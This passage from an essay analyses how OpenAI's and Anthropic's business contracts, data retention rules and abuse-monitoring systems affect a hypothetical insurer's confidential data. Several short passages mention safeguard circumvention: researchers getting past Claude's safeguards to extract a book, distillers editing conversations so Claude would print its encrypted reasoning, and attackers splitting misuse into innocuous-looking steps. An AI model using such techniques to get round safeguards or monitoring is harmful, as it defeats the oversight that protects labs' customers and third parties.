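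Models don't divide their capacity evenly, though. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. They gave each model a short opening passage, repeatedly asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 per cent after the researchers got around its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 produced 4 per cent before refusing to continue. All four models are now old, but the experiment shows that commercial models can memorise very long texts.

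*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that models memorise more of a text the more often it appears in their training data. The insurer's manual isn't all over the internet, as Harry Potter is, but the insurer's software sends the same chapters with every claim. At a thousand claims a day, the burst-pipe rule would appear in the logs 365,000 times a year. A lab that trained on the raw logs could end up with a model that recites the rule. Removing duplicates before training, as labs commonly do, would greatly reduce that risk.

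Removing duplicates would do much less to protect the skill, because the claims all differ. A rival that asked the model for the insurer's payment limit might get only a plausible guess, but could still benefit from the insurer's experience by sending the model a real claim. So a search of the model's answers for the insurer's wording could find nothing even if the insurer had lost much of its advantage.

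### Customers may not train a competing model

The labs also restrict how customers may use their models' output. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to use Output to develop AI models that compete with its products. Customers may still use Output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service, and to build models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models.

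Anthropic's restriction is broader. Customers may not use its services "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models. This wording appears in Anthropic's 2024 standard terms and its later edition for government buyers.

The insurer might run into these clauses if it tried to replace GPT with a model it runs itself. It owns the year of GPT answers about claims that it paid for, and would like to use them to fine-tune an open-weight model. If the new model only sorts claims into "pay" and "investigate", OpenAI's exception should cover it. If it also writes letters and answers questions, as GPT does, OpenAI might call it a competing model, even though the insurer would never sell it. The insurer can avoid the problem by training on its own adjusters' decisions, which are not Output.

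This partly supports Karp's complaint about control, though it isn't theft. The customer owns the answers but can't use them however it likes. The contracts don't put a matching restriction on the labs, which can build a claims product as long as they don't use the insurer's content to do it.

### What a broken promise would cost

If a lab trained on the manual without permission, the insurer would mostly lose future profit as rivals caught up. Contracts often exclude liability for that kind of loss. OpenAI generally excludes lost profits but makes an exception for breaches of confidentiality, which should cover unauthorised training. It also caps its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas found both the general exclusion and the cap still in place in August 2026.

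At a thousand claims a day and thirty cents a claim, the insurer pays about $110,000 a year. If OpenAI had put the insurer's logs into a training set by an ordinary mistake, the insurer could recover at most that amount, no matter how much the manual was worth. That cap shouldn't apply if OpenAI had done it deliberately, as Karp's word "stealing" implies.

Anthropic's terms are harsher on this point. The 2024 standard terms exclude lost profits and cap liability at twelve months' fees. The only exception is for Anthropic's duty to defend customers against outside claims, so there is none for confidentiality or deliberate wrongdoing. The 2025 government edition follows the same pattern but adds exceptions for fraud and for liability that the law doesn't allow a company to exclude. The limits in the standard terms apply only as far as the law permits, so a court or arbitrator might refuse to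 enforce them against deliberate misuse. The insurer could also seek an order to stop the misuse, though an order is of limited use once a model has learned from the data.

A smaller gap in OpenAI's May 2025 version is that its list of clauses that survive the end of the contract leaves out confidentiality. The April 2026 government edition adds it. OpenAI promises to delete Customer Content within thirty days of the contract's end, with some exceptions, so the omission matters more for what its staff may remember than for stored text, though a departing customer would still want the clause to survive.

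### Checking whether the labs keep it

A customer can't enforce a training clause unless it discovers a breach. No public court ruling appears to have tested either lab's clause, but that offers little reassurance because both labs send most disputes to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so a customer could win without other customers hearing about it. Both contracts also rule out class actions.

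Another possible reason for customers' silence is that OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars either side from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. Any of Karp's customers who had signed these terms would have needed OpenAI's permission to complain in public, so their silence is weak evidence that they have no complaints.

Outside auditors examine both companies. OpenAI (2026) reports that it has completed a SOC 2 audit, a standard examination of a service company's controls, covering security and confidentiality. Customers can ask for its latest audit reports once a year. Anthropic offers SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of months. These audits are useful evidence that a company restricts access to data as it claims to, but they aren't designed to trace every document in a training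 set. The insurer should check whether the report describes a control that separates customer logs from training data, and how the auditor tested it.

OpenAI's data processing addendum lets a customer send in its own auditor once a year, at the customer's expense and to the extent that data protection law requires it. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its existing audit reports instead. The audit right covers only personal data. An auditor could ask what happened to a policyholder's name and address, but not what happened to the insurer's rule about burst pipes, which contains no personal data.

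The insurer could also test the models by adding a false rule to its manual, such as an odd payment limit for damage to a fictional brand of boiler, and asking later models about it. If one of them repeated the limit, the insurer would have strong evidence that its text had reached a training set, though it would still have to rule out a leak or an employee's use of a personal account. If none did, that would prove little. Morris and colleagues estimate that most modern models train on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether a typical document was included, and a lab could have learned from the adjusters' corrections without the model memorising the false limit.

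## Data that the training promises may leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on Customer Content, which means Input and Output. But serving a customer also creates data that may be neither. The model writes hidden reasoning, employees rate its answers, safety systems flag conversations, and the lab records how much each customer uses its models. If some of this data isn't Customer Content, a lab could train on it without breaching the training clause. How much that matters to the insurer depends on whether anyone could work out its pricing method from the data.

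### How a model produces hidden reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, then uses them to produce its answer. It generates these reasoning tokens as it does any other text, one at a time, each based on the prompt and what it has written so far. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem.

Suppose the insurer's software sends the model a request for a quote on a house with a flat roof and a 25-year-old boiler. The model's reasoning might start with a base premium of $1,000, add 15 per cent for a flat roof and $60 for a boiler over twenty years old, and lead to the answer "$1,210". The answer alone would reveal one price, but someone who also saw the reasoning would learn two of the insurer's pricing rules, and after a few thousand quotes would probably know them all.

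The insurer can't read these steps. OpenAI doesn't return the reasoning, though customers can request a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, says that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. A different model writes a summary, which Anthropic's newer models omit unless the customer asks for it.

Customers pay the output-token price for all the reasoning, whether or not they see a summary. On OpenAI's API, a model can hit the customer's token limit while still reasoning, and the customer then pays but gets no answer. On several of Anthropic's models, including Claude Fable 5.2, customers can't turn reasoning off.

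A model working on a long task needs access to its earlier hidden reasoning, such as its reason for looking up a policyholder's past claims. Anthropic therefore sends the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and the customer's software returns it with the next message for Anthropic to decrypt. OpenAI does the same for customers whose responses it doesn't store.

The labs hide reasoning largely to stop rivals from distilling their models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how distillers got around the encryption by editing the earlier part of a conversation so that Claude would decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic now checks for such edits on its newest models, though on some of them it checks only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. OpenAI removes reasoning from a conversation in some cases, such as when a customer moves the conversation to another organisation's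 account.

### The consultant's notebook

*Alex Karp was right* (2026), by Adam Fish, defends Karp's accusation with an argument about the models' hidden reasoning. Fish read the labs' contracts after moving his company, Ditto, off Anthropic. He argues that reasoning tokens are not Input, because the customer didn't send them, and may not be Output, because the customer never reads them. If they are neither, the contracts don't establish who owns them, and the promise not to train on Customer Content doesn't apply to them.

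Fish compares the model to a consultant who receives a company's confidential forecast and is asked for next year's headcount budget. The consultant fills a notebook with calculations but hands over only a one-sentence answer. Fish writes that the customer owns the prompt and the answer, while the AI company keeps the notebook.

Fish argues that the models' hidden reasoning is valuable, citing the labs' own behaviour. Anthropic has complained that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to help train competing models. If competitors go to that much trouble for ordinary answers, he argues, the reasoning behind them must be worth more. He also quotes OpenAI's statement, at the launch of its o1 model, that "competitive advantage" was one reason for hiding the reasoning. He thinks the labs will treat customers' data as they treated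 copyrighted work, by transforming it and claiming the result as their own.

Fish has a commercial interest too. Ditto sells software that synchronises data directly between devices, without depending on a cloud, so it benefits if companies become wary of sending data to others' computers. He writes that it is "entirely possible" that the labs train on reasoning tokens, but offers no evidence that they do.

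The 16 million exchanges in the distillation complaint don't show that a lab would want the insurer's reasoning tokens. A rival lab that copies Claude's answers wants Claude's general ability to solve problems. Anthropic already has that ability, and can have Claude produce as much reasoning as it likes about problems Anthropic chooses. The insurer's tokens would add realistic insurance cases and the insurer's rules, which a lab might well want.

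### Whether the contracts cover the reasoning

In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI defines Output as "output from the Services based on the Input". Hidden reasoning fits that definition because the service generates it based on the prompt, and the definition doesn't require that the customer can read it. In earlier business terms, OpenAI (2023) defined Output as something customers "receive", which would have supported Fish's argument better. The later definition drops that verb, but another clause in the agreement still provides that customers "receive Output". OpenAI could use that clause to argue that Output means only what reaches the customer.

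OpenAI's technical guide could support either side. It describes reasoning tokens as coming "in addition to input and output tokens", which supports Fish. But OpenAI bills them as output tokens and places the encrypted reasoning in a part of the response named "output".

Anthropic's wording is a little less favourable to the customer. Its commercial terms define Outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs". The encrypted reasoning arrives inside the response, and *Thinking* describes it as "still generated content". But the same sentence also says it is separate from the "canonical response", so Anthropic could argue that it is not an Output.

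Going by the wording alone, reasoning tokens are probably Output. The best argument for Fish's reading is that the labs can hardly have intended this, since both contracts say the customer owns Output, and a lab that hides its model's reasoning from competitors is unlikely to want every customer to own it. But the training promise uses the same defined term, so if a lab claimed that reasoning tokens aren't Output and customers therefore don't own them, it would also be claiming that the promise doesn't cover them.

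Fish doesn't discuss the confidentiality clauses, which would protect most of the insurer's know-how even if he were right about Output. Those clauses limit what a lab may do with any plainly sensitive business information a customer discloses, not only with Customer Content. The 15 per cent surcharge for flat roofs is confidential when the insurer sends it, and remains so when the model repeats it in its reasoning. Training on that reasoning would also mean using the Input, which the training clause forbids. A consultant who had signed a similar contract couldn't use the client's forecast to advise a competitor, even though he could keep the notebook.

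The harder case is a fact the model infers from the customer's data. Suppose it compares the pricing rules with a batch of claims, finds that flat roofs cost the insurer far more on houses with old gutters, and leaves this out of its answer. The insurer didn't know this fact, so it never disclosed it. OpenAI's confidentiality clause covers information "disclosed by" the customer, so OpenAI could argue that the clause doesn't cover the discovery. The insurer would reply that OpenAI could have made the discovery only by using what the insurer disclosed. The insurer's argument seems stronger, but an arbitrator would have to accept it. This is the real gap in the contracts, and it is much smaller than the one Fish describes.

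The data processing agreements add little protection. OpenAI's addendum covers only personal data, so it protects a policyholder's name in the reasoning but not a surcharge for flat roofs. Anthropic's commercial terms apply its own addendum to data "submitted through the Services". The customer doesn't submit the model's reasoning, at least until the customer's software sends the encrypted copy back.

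Fish wrote that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei could each settle the question in one sentence. Anthropic has since updated *Preserved thinking* without adding one. It acknowledges there that reasoning "can contain private information". On four models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can now reuse it. This protects the insurer if somebody leaks a transcript, but doesn't limit what Anthropic itself may do with the reasoning.

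So anyone who could decrypt the reasoning and collect enough of it could recover the insurer's pricing method. This adds little exposure for the insurer, because its software already sends the pricing rules in the prompt. The added exposure would be larger for a company that sends raw records and has the model find patterns in them. Such a company should ask for a clause stating that Output includes reasoning tokens, whether or not the lab returns them.

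### Ratings and other feedback

Customer feedback is a simpler way for a lab to get material it may use. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets it "use and exploit" a customer's feedback about its services "without restriction or compensation". Anthropic's commercial terms let it use feedback "without obligation to Customer". These terms are reasonable for a suggestion such as "show the policy's start date", since companies don't want to owe royalties on every idea a customer emails them.

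It is unclear how much of a business customer's conversation counts as feedback. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, rating an answer stores "the related conversation as part of your Feedback". The commercial terms don't mention ratings or conversations. Anthropic's permission to train on a whole conversation after a business user clicks thumbs-down appears in the help page described earlier. A business customer could therefore argue that the conversation is still Customer Content and that only the click, or a comment typed with it, is feedback.

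OpenAI's definition of feedback raises the same problem. A complaint that the model got a quote wrong is feedback "regarding the Services", but the pricing rules earlier in the same chat are about insurance. OpenAI also needs the customer's explicit agreement before it uses Customer Content to improve its services, and it is doubtful that an underwriter can give the company's agreement by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

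Feedback could expose the entire pricing method. If an underwriter pastes the method into a chat, gets a bad quote and clicks thumbs-down, the stored conversation contains every surcharge. Claims software that uses the API has no such button, but an engineer who reports a fault and attaches the prompt that caused it may send the same text. The insurer can turn off ratings where the lab allows it, and have engineers reproduce faults with made-up rules.

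### Conversations that safety systems flag

Both labs run classifiers, programs that score text for signs of fraud, malware and other misuse. These classifiers make mistakes. For example, an insurance adjuster who asks how a fraudster might stage a burst pipe could set off a fraud classifier while doing her job.

Opting out of training doesn't protect a conversation on a personal Claude account if the conversation is flagged. The consumer terms that ConductAtlas quotes let Anthropic train on flagged material to improve detection, enforce policies or "advance our safety research". The last purpose could cover much more than improving a fraud filter. The exception isn't new, since an archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms promised not to train on users' private material except for feedback and flagged content.

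Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such exception. For models that it designates as "Covered Models", Anthropic may keep "Inputs, Outputs, and other data" about a customer's use and review them for safety, but the clause doesn't permit training. The words "other data" slightly support Fish's argument, since they show that Anthropic recognises some data as neither Input nor Output.

OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. In its guide to API data, OpenAI lists every API feature and says it doesn't use data from any of them for training.

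OpenAI may also keep "Abusive Customer Content" after a contract ends if the law requires it or if keeping it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. The term covers any Input or Output that violates the agreement's restrictions, including the one on building competing models. If the insurer fine-tuned its own letter-writing model on GPT's answers and OpenAI objected, OpenAI might claim a right to keep some of the material.

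The insurer's software sends pricing rules with every claim, so a flagged prompt would contain them even if a single sentence about fraud triggered the classifier. Somebody with access could then read the rules. Under the business terms, though, being flagged doesn't turn the rules into training data.

### Account and usage records

OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account details, metadata and usage data that contain no Customer Content. Its examples include billing information, usage statistics and support requests. The training clause doesn't cover this data, so OpenAI can analyse it to plan capacity, set prices or decide which products to build.

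A jump in requests on a Monday morning may mean that a storm hit over the weekend, and a slow decline may mean that the insurer is trying another supplier. But two insurers with different surcharges could produce identical traffic, so nobody could work out an insurer's pricing method from its traffic.

The schemas on OpenAI's list are more revealing. A schema is a template that a customer's software can send when it needs an answer in a fixed format. It lists the fields to fill in and sometimes the values allowed in each. OpenAI counts schemas as system data. The insurer's might contain "roof type", "district risk" and "boiler age: under 10, 10 to 20, over 20". Anyone who read it would learn which features the insurer prices on and how it groups boilers by age, but not how much it charges for each group.

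OpenAI gives this definition when explaining which data it may store outside a customer's chosen region, not when describing what it trains on. The definition is also hard to apply, because a schema a customer writes and sends looks very much like Input. The insurer can avoid the problem by using generic labels such as "band A" and "band B" and keeping their meanings in the prompt.

### Research on how people use the models

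According to Kahn, both labs also use anonymised customer data for economic research on how people use their models. A lab can do this by having a model, rather than its staff, read the conversations. The model writes a short description of each conversation with names removed, such as "user asks whether to pay a home insurance claim". Another program converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses the numbers to sort the descriptions into groups. A model then names each group, perhaps "assessing property insurance claims". The lab can discard groups that contain too few customers, and its researchers see only the names and sizes of the rest.

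The insurer's surcharges should disappear when the model writes the description. They might survive if the model includes too much detail, because a filter for personal details wouldn't remove a phrase like "adds 15 per cent for flat roofs", which identifies nobody. Even then, the phrase would be one of thousands in its group and wouldn't appear in the group's name. A lab could learn from the results that insurers are a growing market, but it's very unlikely that it could recover the pricing method.

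Kahn reports that this research covers the consumer services and the labs' direct APIs, but excludes customers who use Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. It could therefore include the insurer's API traffic. Anthropic's terms support the exclusion on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, where Anthropic has no access to a customer's prompts except with Covered Models, whose data it processes on the customer's behalf. In Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic operates Claude itself, so the exclusion depends on Anthropic choosing not to use the data it can access.

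It isn't obvious which part of the business contracts allows this research on API traffic. To write the descriptions, a model has to read the prompts, which are Customer Content. Economic research isn't on OpenAI's list of permitted uses, and it doesn't fit easily within Anthropic's confidentiality clause. The labs could argue that statistics about thousands of customers are no longer any one customer's content, but that wouldn't justify a model reading the prompts. The insurer should ask each lab which clause it relies on and whether a customer can opt out.

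## How long the labs keep prompts and who can read them

By default, both labs keep business customers' prompts for a time to check for abuse. In June 2026, Anthropic began doing this for its strongest models even with customers whose prompts it had agreed not to keep. Three weeks later, Karp asked on CNBC where customers' data is "cached".

### Thirty days by default

OpenAI can keep an ordinary API customer's data in two forms. It keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to thirty days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. It also keeps what it calls application state, the data a feature needs to work. For example, its Responses API stores each response for at least thirty days unless the customer's software disables storage. OpenAI keeps uploaded files, which could include the insurer's claims manual, until the customer deletes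 them or lets them expire.

In ChatGPT Enterprise, the customer's administrators choose how long OpenAI keeps conversations. OpenAI removes deleted conversations within thirty days unless the law requires it to keep them, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

Anthropic's default seems to be at least as long. In June it announced a thirty-day rule for its strongest models, in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, and told customers without a special arrangement that nothing would change for them. This implies that it was already keeping their prompts for thirty days or more.

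The thirty-day limit protects a policyholder's claim file better than it protects the insurer's manual. The insurer may send a claim file only once, but its software sends the same chapters of the manual with every claim, so the lab receives thousands of newer copies before it deletes an old one. At a thousand claims a day, the lab would hold about 30,000 prompts at any moment, and the manual would leave the logs only thirty days after the insurer stopped using the model.

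### Whether staff can read them

When a customer uses an ordinary API account, the lab has the text on its own systems, and some of its staff can read some of it. Journalists often write that the labs have no direct access to enterprise customers' prompts, but this is true only of some arrangements, such as Claude on Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic can't enter the accounts that run its models, and of any text that a lab has not stored.

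For Anthropic's strongest models, no employee can read a retained conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, "for example" when automated systems have flagged possible harm. That wording allows for other reasons, which Anthropic doesn't list. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Eligible customers can get their own audit logs of such access, which would let the insurer check for itself.

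People outside OpenAI may read flagged content. OpenAI says in its list of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle customers' data for it, that it may share this content with a review platform run by one of them. The platform keeps samples only during the review.

The press statement would be more accurate if it said that staff don't browse customers' prompts but may read those that a safety system flags. A reviewer who opens a prompt flagged by mistake, such as the adjuster's question about staged burst pipes, could see the insurer's sixty-day rule. The reviewer is looking for criminals and probably has no interest in insurance, so the insurer is unlikely to be harmed, but it can't claim that nobody outside the company has read its manual.

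### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a lab discards prompts and answers after processing them. Both labs offer this only to customers they approve, so the insurer doesn't get it just by paying for a business account.

Approved OpenAI customers can choose between two controls. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out of the abuse logs but leaves every feature working, including those that store data. Zero data retention does the same for the logs and also disables the setting that stores responses.

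Some features can't work without storage, and these exceptions are the most likely to surprise a customer. On OpenAI's API, zero data retention doesn't cover uploaded files, saved conversations, fine-tuning jobs or batches, which are large sets of requests submitted together. If the insurer sends the day's claims in one overnight batch, OpenAI may keep them until somebody deletes them, even with zero data retention switched on. OpenAI also keeps any image its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such images.

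Anthropic's ordinary arrangement covers its API and products that use the customer's API key, such as Claude Code. It doesn't cover chats in Claude for Work unless the customer negotiates otherwise. The experienced adjuster who explains to Claude for Work why a leak was slow may therefore leave a stored copy of her explanation, even if her employer's claims software leaves none. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and may store prompts and answers when needed to obey the law or "combat misuse". It stores schemas, including any boiler-age bands in them, for up to a day.

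### The court order of 2025

In 2025 the New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI persuaded a court to order it to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content that it would normally have deleted. An ordinary API customer that sent a claims manual in June 2025, expecting OpenAI to delete it within thirty days, would have had its text held for months under that order.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October it was still storing some users' data from April to September, because The New York Times continued to demand it. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open this data and that it would not hand the data to anyone "at this time".

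The order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. OpenAI did store ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, but the court clarified at a hearing that its order excluded them. That exclusion depended on the judge's view of what the case needed, and a judge in another case may decide differently.

### Anthropic's rule of 9 June

By 2 April 2026 Anthropic had completed an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required every prompt and answer for both to be kept for thirty days. The rule applied to customers with zero data retention arrangements and to customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It didn't apply to Anthropic's other models, so a company could keep its old arrangement by not using the new ones.

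Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Someone may send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A spy or an extortionist may divide a job into steps that each look like routine work. A classifier that processes one request and then discards it can't detect these patterns.

Some evidence supports this. In September Anthropic reported an operation against roughly fifty organisations in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the case.

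The argument doesn't establish how long to keep the data, though. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic spoke of storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that should be thirty days. A patient attacker could spread an attack over two months.

Anthropic promised to use the retained text only for safety, not to train new Claude models, and to delete it after thirty days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the retained text stays with the cloud company, though Google's customers must still agree to share it with Anthropic.

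### Why customers objected

Customers with zero data retention agreements had often negotiated them, sometimes because their regulators or clients required it. The research firm Forrester told its clients that week that using the new models voided these agreements for any traffic sent to those models, with no way to opt out. Forrester also warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that any software supplier could switch to Fable 5 before its customers had assessed the model. For example, the firm that transcribes the insurer's phone calls might accept the new terms even if the insurer had refused them.

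The thirty-day window matches one in a White House executive order, but that order concerned labs voluntarily sharing models before release and had nothing to do with customers' prompts. The match is therefore weak support for Forrester's conclusion that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now adjacent. A government could more realistically get prompts with a subpoena.

An adviser to companies on AI told Fortune that many of them had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule and that the industry "totally rejected it". He spoke anonymously because his firm works closely with Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). "Totally" must be an exaggeration, since other customers did use Fable 5 under the rule, but Anthropic's own account supports his general point.

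According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies generally understood the reason for monitoring but had trouble with where the data went and who might read it. A bank that lets another supplier store sensitive data may have to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Some of the material was privileged legal advice or drug-safety reports, which only certain people may see. These companies were willing to have a person check a suspicious conversation, as long as that person worked for them.

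Nobody in this account feared that Anthropic would copy their business. The objections came largely from compliance departments, and would have applied to any supplier that stored the companies' records. Karp's customers may have had other fears, but anger at the rule isn't by itself evidence that companies thought Anthropic was stealing from them.

Anthropic expected the reaction. In an August risk report, it said the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quoted this passage about a week later, just after a competitor had declined to follow. Anthropic has reason to describe its own motives kindly, but a rule that drives away banks would be a poor way to collect their secrets, especially as Anthropic has promised not to train on them.

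### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system that it said would detect the same kind of misuse without giving its staff access to customers' text. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company wrote that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content, an apparent reference to Anthropic, which it did not name.

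Suppose a thief steals the insurer's API key and uses it to prepare to hack another company. In one conversation he asks about weaknesses in that company's software, and in a later one he asks about remote access. Either question alone could come from an honest engineer. The system is meant to connect the two questions as follows.

1. OpenAI's automated classifiers check each request as it arrives, as they did before.
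2. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to storage that the insurer rents from Amazon or Microsoft.
3. OpenAI keeps an index that records where the exchange is, without keeping the exchange itself.
4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together and look for a pattern.
5. If they find one, the insurer gets a full alert, and OpenAI gets only its category and severity.
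6. The insurer's security team opens the stored exchanges and investigates. OpenAI decides from the signal whether to act against the account, and sees the text only if the insurer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal.

The details of storage and the index come from *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's reading of OpenAI's technical guide. Convective also says that the records expire after thirty days and that the customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI therefore decides how long the records stay in storage that the insurer owns.

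The customer can also hold an encryption key, without which OpenAI cannot decrypt the stored records. The customer must still give OpenAI's software access to the text so that the automated check can run. The keys and access rules are meant to prevent people from reading it.

OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after warning them in writing, a condition its August announcement didn't mention. It can do this in two ways. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI may impose where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag.

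OpenAI can therefore do to one customer roughly what Anthropic did to all its customers in June. The difference still matters to an honest insurer, because OpenAI is unlikely to single it out for Safety Retention. Private Retention is harder to predict, because the clause gives no test for when OpenAI may impose it. A company that chose OpenAI for its zero-retention promise should ask for such a test in its contract.

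### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic responded on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than a hundred customers, including large American banks. Until the system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, which ended the June rule for them after twelve weeks.

Here the insurer's prompts and answers go into its own account with a cloud provider. The insurer controls the encryption keys, the rules on who may open the data and the logs of who has. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic across sessions and accounts, looking for stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Anthropic didn't say how long the window was when it announced the system.

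If the checks found the thief's pattern, they would produce what Anthropic calls a Safety Case and send it to the insurer. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the insurer's security team has to look up the conversations in its own storage. No one at Anthropic or the cloud provider may read those conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the checks and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

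Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. The customer also needs staff to handle the alerts. Wells Fargo, which helped design the system, has plenty of security staff, but a regional insurer may have only four, who already have other alerts to read.

Storage in its own account, its own encryption keys and fully automated review are separate options, and the insurer also has to turn on each one. If it turned on the storage but not the automated review, it couldn't assume that Anthropic's staff had no access to its data.

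| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, with zero data retention | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Customer's own cloud storage | Customer's own cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | Customer can hold a key that OpenAI needs for decryption | Customer |
| What the automated check reads | Related exchanges, from those flagged or sampled | A rolling window of the customer's traffic |
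| What signal goes to whom | Full alert to the customer; category and severity to OpenAI | Safety Case, without prompts or answers, to the customer |
| Who reviews the text | Customer's staff; OpenAI's only if the customer shares it | Customer's staff |

The designs are similar enough that most customers could accept either. They differ most when the customer is the one misusing the model. A criminal who has set up a company won't investigate its alerts. OpenAI's signal gives it some basis for closing the account. Anthropic leaves the Safety Case to the customer and relies on the classifiers that check each request as it arrives. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that these classifiers still apply to all traffic, but Anthropic argued in June that they miss the most sophisticated attacks. Restricting the system to eligible customers reduces this problem, since a criminal's new company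 is unlikely to qualify.

Both systems also weaken the case for the June rule, because they show that a lab can look for patterns across requests without holding the customer's text. Anthropic may not have been able to build such a system by 9 June, and it had a powerful model to release. But its argument for monitoring was always stronger than its argument for keeping the copies on its own computers.

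Under either system the copy still exists, and the customer is now responsible for protecting it. A thief who gets into the insurer's storage could find weeks of claims there, and a court could order the insurer to produce them. Convective advises customers to cover these records in their own access controls and retention policies, since many compliance teams will have taken "zero retention" to mean that no such records exist.

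### What customers could use by December 2026

According to Convective, OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September. On 25 November Sam Altman announced a test of another product, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), it uses confidential computing, which isolates data inside the processor so that whoever runs the machine can't read it. The product is in early (alpha) testing, and OpenAI has not published a price.

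Anthropic's system took longer to arrive. The company had aimed to make it broadly available in the autumn. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it had reached public beta by 24 November. Customers could use it on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, but not yet through Microsoft's Foundry.

The June rule still covers everyone else. Anthropic applied it to Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and keeps prompts and answers for at least thirty days unless a customer has an exception. The temporary offer of zero data retention now includes Fable 5.2, but only for a customer's "own internal business applications". The insurer could use the model under this offer to assess claims, but a chatbot that answers policyholders' questions might not count as internal. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer.

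### Karp's question about the cache

When Karp asked on 1 July where a customer's data is kept, data sent to Anthropic's best publicly available model was kept for thirty days by someone other than the customer, and no contract could change that. His question was timely, whether or not he had this rule in mind. Nothing had changed since the spring for OpenAI's customers with zero data retention or for Anthropic's customers on older models.

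The rule doesn't support Karp's word "stealing". Anthropic announced it openly, gave a plausible reason and restricted the use of the data, and keeping a copy of the manual doesn't change any model's weights. The insurer would still be worse off than before, because someone could break into the lab's storage, a court could order the lab to keep the logs, as one did in 2025, or an employee could misuse them. The lab might also change its policy again while it still had the data.

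The June rule made that last risk real. Companies had negotiated zero data retention, and some had promised their own clients that no AI supplier would store their data. Anthropic then released a better model on different terms, so these companies had to accept the new terms or stay with the old models. An insurer that had built its claims process around Claude, expecting to move to each new version as it came out, had to consult its lawyers before moving to this one.

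## How a lab could learn from customers and compete with them

A lab can keep every promise it has made about training and still become a customer's rival. Karp raised this possibility by saying customers should ask whether a supplier will enter their business. Eleven days later, Satya Nadella offered an economic theory to support this concern, though most of it depends on training.

### Nadella's argument that customers pay twice

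Nadella's *The Reverse Information Paradox*, published on X on 12 July 2026, begins with a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they see it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. Patents help because they let inventors disclose an invention without giving up the rights to it.

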